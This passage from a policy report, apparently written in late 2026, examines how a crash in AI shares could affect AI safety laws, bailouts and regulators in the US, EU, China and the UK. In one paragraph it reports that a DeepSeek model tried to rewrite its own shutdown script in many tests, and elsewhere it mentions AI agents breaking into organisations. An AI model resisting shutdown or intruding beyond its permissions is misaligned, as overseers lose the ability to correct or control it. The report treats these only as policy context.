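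He argues that Congress acts in a crisis but comes up with few new ideas during one. He told Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that the United States got a consumer finance agency after 2008 partly because Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed one in an article before the crisis. Larger ideas, such as banking at post offices, got much of their attention about five years too late.

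None of Ramzanali's eight groups of proposals is about catastrophic risk. He mentions terrorism with AI-designed biological weapons only as a separate crisis that also deserves planning. But several of his ideas could affect AI safety anyway:

| Proposal | How it would work | Possible effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Public cloud | Public bodies such as the national laboratories buy failed data centres cheaply | Outside researchers get computing for safety experiments |
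| Separation of AI software from infrastructure | AI developers can't own data centres or design chips, so Google would sell its cloud business | Independent cloud companies could report unusually large training runs, if a law required it |
| Cloud customer checks | Cloud companies must know who their customers are | Criminals find it harder to rent computing anonymously |
| Equal access to models | Developers must not discriminate between customers | Without an exemption, developers may struggle to limit a dangerous model to trusted users |
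| New digital regulator | One agency handles privacy, competition and transparency | Congress could add safety duties later |
| Worker support | Higher unemployment pay, and public jobs for laid-off programmers | Governments gain technical staff who could test models |

The survival of AI safety rules would probably depend most on the regulator. Nanotechnology's safety rules lasted when they were part of a larger law, and if Congress created an agency to prevent another crash, AI safety rules would similarly be part of a broader mandate. But the agency's staff would also have to work on privacy and competition, and they might give those priority over safety.

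Scherer, a fellow at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, argues mainly against a government bailout of AI companies. He expects the companies to ask for help on the grounds that America has to beat China, that AI is too big to fail, or that the crash wasn't their fault. He would let them go bankrupt and would spend public money on workers, pensioners and small businesses instead. He would also stop the technology giants from buying OpenAI, Anthropic or the smaller cloud companies cheaply.

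He borrows the distinction between overt and covert bailouts from the legal scholar Cheryl Block. Overt bailouts include loans and share purchases. In a covert bailout, the government waives a tax or another legal obligation, or lets a giant company buy a struggling competitor when antitrust law would normally forbid it. The airlines got both kinds after the attacks of September 2001. They received public money, and when that wasn't enough, regulators let them merge.

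Covert bailouts could do more direct damage to AI safety than anything else in this debate. The government could grant a struggling developer's request for relief from testing or reporting rules without spending money, and voters who would be furious about a $50 billion loan might not notice. Hendrix called the politics of an AI bailout "pretty poisonous". Ramzanali agreed about cheques to companies, but worried more about tax breaks and overpriced government contracts.

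Refusing all help would also have disadvantages for safety, because a government that lends money can demand something in return. Ramzanali opposes bailouts but says that any relief should come with public benefits, such as public ownership of shares. Access for government testers could be another condition. Scherer's proposed ban on takeovers raises a different problem, because a bankrupt developer's models would need a new owner. A technology giant might be worse for competition than an unknown buyer but safer as the owner of a powerful model. If legislators adopted the ban, they would also need a rule about who may buy the weights.

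Scherer is openly hostile to concern about extinction, and in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* he criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for warning that superintelligent AI might threaten humanity. He calls such fears speculative and thinks they help the industry, because politicians who believe that AI is about to transform everything end up debating on the industry's terms. He bases this partly on the claim that language models can't be made reliable and that AI agents just amplify their mistakes. Events in 2026 have made that claim outdated, since models can now break into well-defended organisations, which requires more than producing plausible text.

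Scherer's economic argument doesn't depend on this view of the technology. Railways transformed America, yet investors in the 1870s built far more track than anyone could use, and a long depression followed. Many data-centre loans fall due within a few years, so a crash could come just because revenue arrived late. But his hostility shows how hard it would be to build the broad alliance that *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* calls for. Scherer and the safety movement could agree on blocking a bailout, but they would probably disagree about why AI needs regulating.

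Baker also wants bankruptcy instead of bailouts. Shareholders would lose everything, but any useful part of a company would keep operating. Deposit insurance would protect bank customers, and the federal government would cover most of what failed insurers owed to people with annuities. His main concern is the drop in spending. AI investment is close to $1 trillion a year, and with his estimate of lost consumption the total drop would be around $2 trillion. He would replace it with public spending on education, health care, childcare and clean energy.

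Nothing on that list concerns AI models, but the approach would be good for publicly funded safety bodies. A government trying to spend $2 trillion would have no reason to close a small testing institute to save money. If it tried to reduce the deficit instead, such an institute would be easy to cut, because few voters would miss it.

Opposition to bailouts crosses party lines. The Revolving Door Project, a progressive group, warns that voters may turn against both parties if politicians don't firmly oppose bailouts. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, complains in *When the AI bubble bursts, guess who pays* that taxpayers take the risk while private companies keep the reward. A promise not to rescue AI companies is therefore much easier to agree on than a safety law.

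A crash need not push safety off the agenda. The House progressives who drew up demands for the aftermath of a crash belong to Greg Casar's caucus, and his office also published the August 2026 letter demanding hearings on break-ins by AI agents. The same politicians can evidently care about both economic fallout and safety. But Congress has limited time for votes, and in 2002 the Senate passed an accounting law while an online privacy bill ran out of time. Safety advocates could learn from Ramzanali and have a short clause ready to add to someone else's financial bill.

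### Would AI be any less dangerous?

In August 2024 technology shares briefly lost $800 billion in value, according to Platformer's *Three reasons we’re in an AI bubble (and four reasons we’re not)*. Commentators began asking whether AI was a bust. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, replied in a newsletter that month that the case for AI safety had never depended on the boom. She saw no reason to think that machines can't reason as well as people and much faster, and she argued that people will keep trying to build such machines because they would be extremely valuable. She also argued that releasing systems that act on their own would be very dangerous, because nobody knows how to supervise them properly.

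Piper thought the next models might well disappoint, in which case many start-ups would fail and progress would continue more slowly. She thought the right response would be relief at having more time to work out a policy, but she expected to hear "it turns out we didn't need AI safety" instead. Many people, she reasoned, took "AI safety" to mean a prediction of superintelligence within a few years, and they would drop the concern when the prediction failed. Leicht made the same point a year later.

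Her scenario of disappointing models hasn't happened. In 2026 Anthropic judged one of its models too dangerous to release, and the question is now how to manage existing systems. That strengthens her conclusion, because a crash wouldn't remove those systems or the knowledge of how to build them.

People concerned about other harms make a similar argument. Ash Center researchers at Harvard argue that the damage from generative AI will outlast the hype, because nobody can put the carbon back in the ground. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that concentrated risk in the industry could harm the country "whether or not" the bubble burst.

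The best objection to Piper is that training advanced models is expensive, so a deep crash would delay the most dangerous ones, and a law that seemed urgent in 2026 might be able to wait. I would accept that if the crash cut spending by 70% and lasted several years. But after a 30% fall, the amount of equipment in use would keep growing for two more years, so legislators couldn't count on much of a delay.

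A second problem is that a good argument may not persuade anyone. Global warming didn't slow down in 2008, but Americans became less worried about it. Piper argues that politicians should keep safety rules after a crash, but Leicht gives reasons to expect they won't.

### How the cause of the crash would decide between them

If lenders stopped financing AI while the models kept improving, the experts' predictions would still look accurate. Politicians would mostly argue about debt, bailouts and jobs, as Ramzanali and Scherer expect, and safety policy would suffer more from neglect than from ridicule.

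A crash would hurt the experts most if people became disappointed with AI itself. The experts would deserve some of the criticism if models had really stopped improving, but a lack of profit alone might damage their reputations just as much.

An accident that brought down AI shares would give critics their best chance. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* treats an accident and a crash as alternatives, but one could cause the other. None of these writers plans for a crash that investors blame on a safety rule. In that case, advocates would have to defend the rule immediately, so Leicht's advice to stay quiet would be a mistake.

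Scherer also considers a "lucky recession", in which a war, tariffs or some other outside shock sets off the crash. AI companies could then present themselves as innocent victims. They would get help more easily, and critics would have a harder time turning people's anger into restrictions.

Each view would look wrong if certain things happened:

| View | Kind of crash that suits it best | What would count against it |
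|---|---|---|
| A crash discredits safety policy | Models stop improving, or politicians believe they have | A year later, safety bills have kept their sponsors and legislators still ask the same experts for advice |
| A crash gives critics a chance to pass strict rules | An accident brings down AI shares | AI shares stay low for two and a half years and no major legislature passes new binding limits on developers |
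| Politicians turn to bailouts, jobs and market structure | Lenders stop financing AI | The main law passed in response to the crash also requires safety tests or incident reports |
| The danger doesn't depend on the market | Money runs out while models keep improving | The best models stop improving for two years after spending falls |

The two-and-a-half-year limit is slightly longer than Congress took to pass Sarbanes-Oxley after the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000.

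A stalled safety bill would fit either of two of these views. Legislators might have stopped believing the experts, or they might still believe them but be too busy with unemployment. Their questions at hearings would help show which. If they were too busy, advocates could attach a safety clause to a financial bill and hope that few people objected. If they no longer believed the experts, the clause would need a sponsor with no record of predictions about AI.

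## The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 and what policy did next

American AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, partly because investors feared new restrictions on AI. Most of the history so far concerns how falling prices affect regulation. In this case, fear of regulation also helped push prices down, so cause and effect are harder to separate.

### A call to slow down, followed by a record

Over the weekend of 12–13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a deliberate, worldwide slowdown in AI development. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.

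On Monday 14 September Nvidia fell 3.4%, and SoftBank, a Japanese group with a large stake in OpenAI, fell more than 10% in Tokyo. But the Nasdaq lost only 0.6%, and more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Some of those that rose were software firms whose shares had fallen earlier because investors feared competition from AI, such as Autodesk, which gained 7.8%.

Even the small fall in the Nasdaq had other possible causes. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported that oil cost more than $105 a barrel and that traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week. SoftBank had a separate problem, because Altman had just said that OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027.

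President Trump rejected the warnings. He wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and later told a conference that the danger was "a hoax", according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

Three weeks later, on 6 October, the Nasdaq closed at a record. Either investors didn't expect a slowdown, or they didn't think it would cost them much.

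### October and November

The next fall started before election day. In late October the Nasdaq lost 2.58% in one day over the cost of AI infrastructure, as The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* (2026) reported. Worse followed when the big companies published their results. Lang and Uberti (2026), in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*, describe three disappointments in two days:

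- **Alphabet** lost 13%, its worst day ever, after growth in search advertising slowed, partly because people were using Google's AI mode.
- **Amazon** reported plunging free cash flow, the money left over after running costs and investment.
- **Intel** lost 29% after it forecast weak sales of personal computers, which the AI boom had made more expensive by driving up the price of memory chips.

Investors were asking whether nearly $1 trillion of AI spending would ever pay off, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026). Baker cites CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, as one of the large investors that had begun to retreat.

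Smaller companies also had trouble borrowing. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, rent out AI computing and depend heavily on debt, which rising interest rates had made more expensive. Shares in both had fallen by at least half since 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). By 5 November it cost about $12.70 a year to insure $100 of CoreWeave's debt against default, a record.

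Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Nevada, Georgia and Michigan, according to 金融界's *民主党拿下参众两院多数引发AI数据中心监管担忧，纳指跌5.52%* (2026). On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reported that opponents of data centres complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

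Two days later the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, its worst day since Trump announced his tariffs in April 2025. The main index of chip shares lost 12.25%, its worst day since March 2020.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite at close | Below the October record |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | 26,186 | – |
| 6 October | about 27,600 | 0% |
| 4 November | about 25,700 | 7% |
| 5 November | 24,315 | 11.9% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 12.4% |

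The 5 November figures come from Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026), and the two approximate levels are calculated from the percentages. The December figure is from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). The chip index did much worse than the Nasdaq, losing a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

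The fall counts as a correction under this report's definition. A collapse would require the Nasdaq to fall below about 13,800 by October 2028, 43% below its level on 4 December. It would also require the largest cloud companies to cut capital spending by 30%, and there was no sign of that.

### How much of the fall was fear of regulation?

Most accounts of the 5 November fall treated the election as the main cause. Nam (2026), in *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout*, reported that investors feared Congress and the states would crack down on AI and data centres. Nicastro (2026), in *Markets Plummet On AI Fears*, reported that analysts blamed both possible regulation and doubts about whether the building boom could last. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) cautioned that nobody had shown the election was the only cause.

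It clearly wasn't the only cause of the correction. The Nasdaq lost about 3,300 points between its record and 5 November, about 1,400 of them on the last day. More than half of the fall had happened by 4 November, mostly because of earnings and debt. Some investors may have sold early because they expected the Democrats to win, but Alphabet's advertising and Intel's computer sales had little to do with politics.

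The timing of the fall on 5 November is also odd, because investors already knew the main results on the 4th, when the Dow Jones index of large companies had its best day after a midterm election since 1982. In *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, Gioino (2026) called the fall a delayed reaction to the new Democratic governors, who might pause data-centre construction. That is plausible, since data-centre shares had already fallen on the 4th while the rest of the market rose. Fear of a recession doesn't explain the fall, because the economic news on the 5th was fairly good.

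The pattern of losses across companies also fits a fear of construction limits better than a fear of safety rules. Several data-centre operators lost more than 14% and the chip maker AMD lost 17%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost 2% to 4%. If investors had mainly feared rules on testing advanced models, the companies that develop them should have lost more. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity that the United States was expected to add in 2028. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) also linked the losses at equipment suppliers to the votes against data centres.

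Investors therefore seem to have worried much more about where companies could build than about how they tested their models. The difference between the 0.6% fall after the slowdown calls and the 5.5% fall after the election doesn't measure the cost of either policy, because Amodei could only ask other companies to slow down, while a governor can hold up a building project.

Fear of regulation also makes it harder to tell whether the fall in share prices led to later policy. If the new Congress passes an AI safety law in 2027, the law will have followed a fall in share prices, as Banner's theory about crashes and new securities rules would predict. But the election could have caused both the law and the fall, by giving power to politicians who wanted the law and by frightening investors who expected it. In that case, the law might have passed even if share prices had kept rising.

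### What kept growing

Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, twice that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). But that quarter ended in late October, so most of those sales came before the worst of the fall. Orders for new data centres take many months to cancel or complete, so a decision in November to cut back might not show in Nvidia's accounts until well into 2027.

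Spending plans give a better idea of what the companies expected. AI investment was still heading for almost $1 trillion a year, but there were some signs of caution. The Straits Times reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of data-centre projects by Nebius and two other suppliers, though this was a much smaller step than a 30% cut.

Anthropic's share sale was the clearest test of whether investors had lost faith in AI. On 5 November some analysts wondered whether the company would have to delay the sale. It went ahead on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The shares fell below their offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune. Investors had become pickier, but they were still willing to put a record sum into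 an AI company whose chief executive had called for a slowdown two months earlier.

### Safety steps in the month after 5 November

The following steps on AI safety came between the worst day of the fall and early December:

| Date | Step | Planned before 5 November? |
|---|---|---|
| November | Trump and President Xi of China discuss "joint guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen | Partly: they had agreed on an AI dialogue in September |
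| 18 November | OpenAI describes its safety checks and says it paused some training | Unclear |
| 24 November | China reports on its work on international AI standards | Yes: the work takes years |
| 30 November | Amodei suggests a speed limit on AI that improves itself; OpenAI's leaders propose limits on capability | Both develop September's calls for a slowdown |
| 1 December | The UK AI Security Institute publishes tests of two OpenAI models | Yes: testing is its regular work |
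| 3 December | The White House gives six companies dates for safety teams and outside auditors | Yes: the companies made the commitments in September |
| 3 December | DeepSeek publishes a policy on severe risks | Unclear |
| By 4 December | Anthropic moves a large training run from November to January | No: this changed an earlier plan |

*The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes the Shenzhen talks, and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) gives the White House dates. The British institute's results come from its own announcement. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) covers most of the company steps. Members of Congress kept promoting three major bills to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law by 4 December.

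Nobody seems to have cited falling share prices as a reason for or against any of these steps. Most continued efforts that began before the fall, which suggests that a correction doesn't quickly interrupt work already under way. They are weaker evidence about whether officials would have started anything new.

DeepSeek's policy is the most detailed of the new steps. The company publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards. It will now decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to release the weights, and will test models intended for download without the protections of its online service. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area DeepSeek puts a model in one of three tiers:

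- **L1:** The model is less capable than the best downloadable model, and DeepSeek can release it after ordinary safety checks.
- **L2:** It at least matches the best downloadable model but not the best models that companies keep on their own servers. Release requires extra analysis, safeguards and the approval of an internal ethics committee.
- **L3:** It at least matches the best models of any kind. DeepSeek will release the weights only if tests show a sufficient margin of safety.

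The most likely prompt for this policy was an embarrassing test result from about a week earlier. The research group Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the company's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). But the policy might have taken longer than a week to write. As 刘 points out, it is also unclear whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. The ethics committee consists mainly of DeepSeek's own staff.

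The pauses in training may have had a financial motive, because a company that is short of money has a reason to postpone an expensive training run and looks better if it cites safety. This is unlikely in Anthropic's case, since it had just raised $81 billion. It is harder to rule out for OpenAI, which had put off its own share sale. But OpenAI's leaders had already called for slower development in September, when AI shares were still close to their peak.

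### Did anyone use the fall to argue for lighter rules?

On the evening of 5 November, Trump said that voters should blame themselves for the fall (Berkowitz 2026, *Trump says voters should blame themselves for stock market rout*). He was still blaming others almost three weeks later, according to *Trump, 80, Spews Delusional Reason Markets Are Tanking* (Fiallo 2026). A strongly partisan commentary critical of Trump blamed the losses in late November on a scandal involving Nvidia and the administration (Easley 2026, *As Everything Falls Apart, Trump Blames Democrats For Stock Market Crash*), but that explanation has little other support.

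Trump's complaint implies that restricting AI costs people their savings, which opponents of safety rules could easily use as an argument against them. But he blamed the people who had elected Democrats, not tests or incident reports. Four weeks later, his White House set dates for the commitments on safety teams and auditors. He had an obvious chance to use the fall to weaken AI safety policy by letting those commitments lapse, but he didn't.

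No government seems to have delayed or weakened an AI safety measure because of the fall, either. The European Union postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, but it made that decision in July (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*), almost three months before the Nasdaq's record. The delay is therefore part of the no-crash baseline, not an effect of the market.

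The lack of visible opposition is weaker evidence than it seems. Congress was waiting for its new members to take office in January, and the companies had little reason to campaign in public before then. If a lobbyist had told a senator in private that safety rules would frighten investors, there would be no public record of it.

### China's larger fall

Chinese AI shares began falling earlier than American ones and fell much further. By 27 October the STAR50, an index of leading Chinese AI and chip companies, had lost 40% in less than four months, or about $480 billion, according to The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). The Nasdaq was then 6% below its record. Many of those who lost money in China were small investors. Small investors had ordered 8,000 times as many shares in the robot maker Unitree as were available to them, and the price halved after trading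 started in August.

China is in one respect a better test than the United States, because traders blamed the crash there mainly on high share prices, tax bills and the threat that other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres, rather than on fear of AI safety rules. The index had traded at nearly 250 times its companies' earnings over the past year, and it still traded at about 100 times after the crash, compared with 30 for the Nasdaq 100.

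China's AI rules kept getting stricter as shares fell. Mills reported that in September the government published a new version of its AI safety framework, extending it to agents and to models anyone can download. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) found that enforcement intensified during the year, largely because of rules on labelling AI-generated content.

Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that under an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court, the provider of a generative AI program is liable for harm only if it was at fault. But according to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous, and the standard for robots is stricter.

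In early November China's government was preparing safety standards to cover AI from development to use, without a timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). Three weeks later, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), officials announced that China and several other countries had written a guideline on deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of models.

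The fall probably didn't cause this tightening, since much of the work had started earlier. But the episode does show that a 40% loss in AI shares doesn't always lead a government to relax its rules within a few months. China's leaders, however, don't face competitive elections, and they want AI rules partly to control what people can say and see. An American or European government would have more to fear from angry investors and companies.

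### From a 12% fall to a 50% fall

The month after 5 November should change a forecast only slightly, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose somebody thought before the fall that there was a 50% chance that politicians back away from AI safety when AI shares drop. If they do, the chance of seeing a clear retreat within a month might be 30%, because legislatures are slow. If they don't, there might still be a 5% chance of a retreat for some other reason. After a month with no retreat, the probability becomes

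(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.42

or 42%. That is a small change, and it concerns corrections. For a collapse the change should be smaller still, since politicians might ignore a 12% loss and panic over a 50% one.

The fall in AI shares barely tested the funding route, because money was still flowing into AI companies. It didn't test the lobbying route much either, since the largest companies stayed rich and had to adjust to a new Congress anyway. It tested the attention route best, but the calls for a slowdown and the break-ins by AI agents were keeping safety in the news. In a collapse, unemployment and bank losses might replace safety in the news.

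The autumn shows more about how quickly people start assigning blame. Trump blamed the voters within four hours of the market's close on 5 November, before anyone could know how much of the fall the election had caused. If a collapse came soon after a new safety law, its supporters would probably have to defend the law on the first day.

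## Forecast for laws, government institutes and international bodies

Most AI safety laws and public bodies would probably still exist three years after a collapse, though some bodies would have lost much of their staff and some laws would rarely be enforced. Laws already in force are the most likely to survive. The most fragile arrangements depend on one president or on two governments staying on good terms, and they could easily end even without a collapse.

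### Europe's duties for the largest models

The EU AI Act treats general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, separately from "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable ones, "models with systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties began in August 2025 and the Commission could enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

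The delays of July 2026 did not affect these duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) moved the main rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The same law widened the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act overregulates, and more people would listen to critics like her after a collapse.

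A statute can change quickly when the institutions agree. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 and it was law by 27 July 2026. That took eight months during a boom, so the EU could postpone the model duties within three years of a crash.

The European Union has less reason to loosen its AI rules. Most of the companies with the largest models are American or Chinese, so looser rules would mainly help foreign companies, while European firms that build products on those models benefit from the documentation the rules require. Pressure from Washington is a bigger danger, because an American government trying to rescue its AI companies could demand lighter European rules in trade talks.

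Enforcement is the weak point. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's safety unit would be able to demand access to models and that fines could reach 3% of worldwide turnover. By October the unit had about 40 people, according to a *New York Times* article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Their pay comes from the EU budget, and the next long-term budget starts in 2028. Under the July law, the Commission is to give the office adequate resources, but "without prejudice" to that budget, so no particular amount is guaranteed.

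The rules have defenders. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was too weak, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised to keep enforcing them. The Commission's detailed procedures for examining models and fining companies took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. But the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it is unclear whether even a large enforcement team could have acted on the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

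The closest past case is Europe's 1995 privacy directive, which stayed in force throughout the dot-com crash while the authorities enforcing it lacked resources. A collapse in AI investment would most likely leave the AI Act in force too, but shrink the budget for enforcing it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

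The law created no new regulator, so there is no separate budget to abolish. But both offices depend on California's state budget, which relies heavily on taxes on investment gains, so a fall in AI shares would hurt California sooner than most governments.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, where California usually allows 15 days. It also sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services, which normally charges companies for the cost of supervising them. If the department does the same here, the office will be fairly safe from a state budget crisis but will depend on fees from a handful of developers that might be in financial trouble themselves.

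Repealing either state's law would save companies little, since the largest ones already published safety plans before the laws required it. Governors and legislators in both states can also claim credit for the laws. The main threat comes from the federal government. President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and Congress could override them. The Trahan–Obernolte draft would have replaced many state AI laws while adding federal safety rules, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

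After a collapse, companies could present a single national standard as help that costs taxpayers nothing. A ban on state laws that offered nothing in return would be harder to pass. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against one in July 2025. The nearest precedent is California's licensing law for crypto companies, which the state kept but delayed by a year.

### What a crash does to thresholds

The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute, the number of operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25. A crash wouldn't change that number, but it would change who can afford to reach it. The cost of renting the chips is

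cost = operations / operations per chip-hour × rent per chip-hour

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. Reaching 10^25 operations therefore takes about 6.9 million chip-hours.

| Threshold | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Cost at $1 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 operations | $14 million | $7 million |
| California, 10^26 operations | $139 million | $69 million |

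Salaries, data and failed training runs add to the cost, while newer chips do the same work for less. Even so, some small companies could afford to exceed the EU's compute threshold even before a chip surplus lowered rental prices.

More efficient training could also leave some strong models below the thresholds. The EU can handle this better than California, because the Commission can designate a model below its threshold as having systemic risk if it is capable enough, whereas California's legislature would have to change the threshold.

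Revenue thresholds do respond to a crash. A developer with yearly revenue R, in millions of dollars, drops below California's $500 million line if its revenue falls by more than

1 − 500 / R

A company with $600 million in revenue would fall to the law's $500 million threshold if its revenue dropped by about 17%, while a company with $10 billion would have to lose 95%. The largest developers would therefore stay covered, but middle-sized ones could be freed from the heavier duties the following year. Mergers could keep more developers covered, because the law counts the revenue of affiliates. If Microsoft bought a struggling developer, that developer would count as large however little it earned.

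Maximum fines would shrink too, because the EU sets them at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a company's turnover fell from €10 billion to €2 billion, its maximum fine would fall from €300 million to €60 million.

### Who answers for a bankrupt developer's models?

If a buyer takes over the whole company, the company's duties normally continue. But buyers in a bankruptcy often want only certain assets, and American courts can let them buy these free of most earlier claims. A buyer could therefore acquire a model's weights without any clear responsibility for them.

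Under EU law, the provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give several examples of providers, but none of them bought a finished model from somebody else. The answer probably depends on what the buyer does:

- **It releases a model that nobody had released before.** The buyer is the first to put the model on the market, so the Commission would probably treat it as the provider.
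- **It keeps selling a model that was already on the market.** The buyer could argue that the provider was the bankrupt company, which no longer exists.
- **It trains the model further.** By the Commission's rule of thumb, it becomes the provider if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 2 × 10^25, far more than ordinary adaptation needs.

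The Commission would have a strong reason to hold the buyer responsible in all three cases, because otherwise nobody would be. But its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act, which could take years.

A buyer who accepted responsibility might still escape the strictest duties. When a provider notifies the Commission of a model and disputes that it has systemic risk, the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at that time. If AI kept improving after a crash, a buyer who notified the Commission of a 2026 model in 2029 could argue that it was no longer one of the most advanced. The buyer would have to prove this, and the Commission would also consider how much computing went into the model. But a model that could break into company networks in 2026 might still be able to do so in 2029, even if newer models had overtaken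 it.

California has a similar gap. SB 53 defines a developer as somebody who trained a model or began to, so a buyer who only runs the model is not a developer. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by making whoever received full rights to a model responsible for it. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments then replaced most of that version with wording modelled on California's.

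After Toysmart's bankruptcy led to a privacy fight over its customer list, Congress took five years to let courts appoint an ombudsman to examine sales of personal data. The federal government can already block some foreign purchases of American companies on security grounds, but that power doesn't help if the highest bidder is an American firm with no safety staff. Legislators could pass a short clause making whoever controls a model's weights responsible for the model before anyone needs it.

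### The American center and the British institute

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government but has no statute of its own. Congress funds it through its parent agency, NIST. The 2026 budget agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research but CAISI only "up to" $10 million.

The White House wants CAISI to grow. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026) puts its budget at $11 million and the request for 2027 at $28 million. The same request would cut NIST's laboratories by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so CAISI can evidently gain support even when its parent agency faces cuts. Part of the reason is its mandate, which includes helping American AI to dominate foreign competitors as well as testing for cyber, chemical and biological dangers. Politicians who lost interest in catastrophic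 risk after a crash might still want CAISI to examine Chinese models.

CAISI has support in both parties. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill to put it into law, with $20 million a year until 2032 and a slightly different name. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal until the bill was closer to a vote. As with nanotechnology, the bill would authorise the spending but not provide the money. A statute would still help, since American agencies with one have been about half as likely to end as those without. Funding for 2027 was still unsettled in early December, with a temporary measure due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

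The UK AI Security Institute has no statute either. It is part of the science and technology department and had about £66 million a year from general taxation in 2025, roughly eight times CAISI's budget. The government's 2025 spending plans run to 2028–29, but ministers can reopen them, and a new spending review is due in 2027. A Conservative government founded the institute and a Labour one kept it, whereas ministers closed many earlier British agencies after a change of government. The next general election must take place by August 2029.

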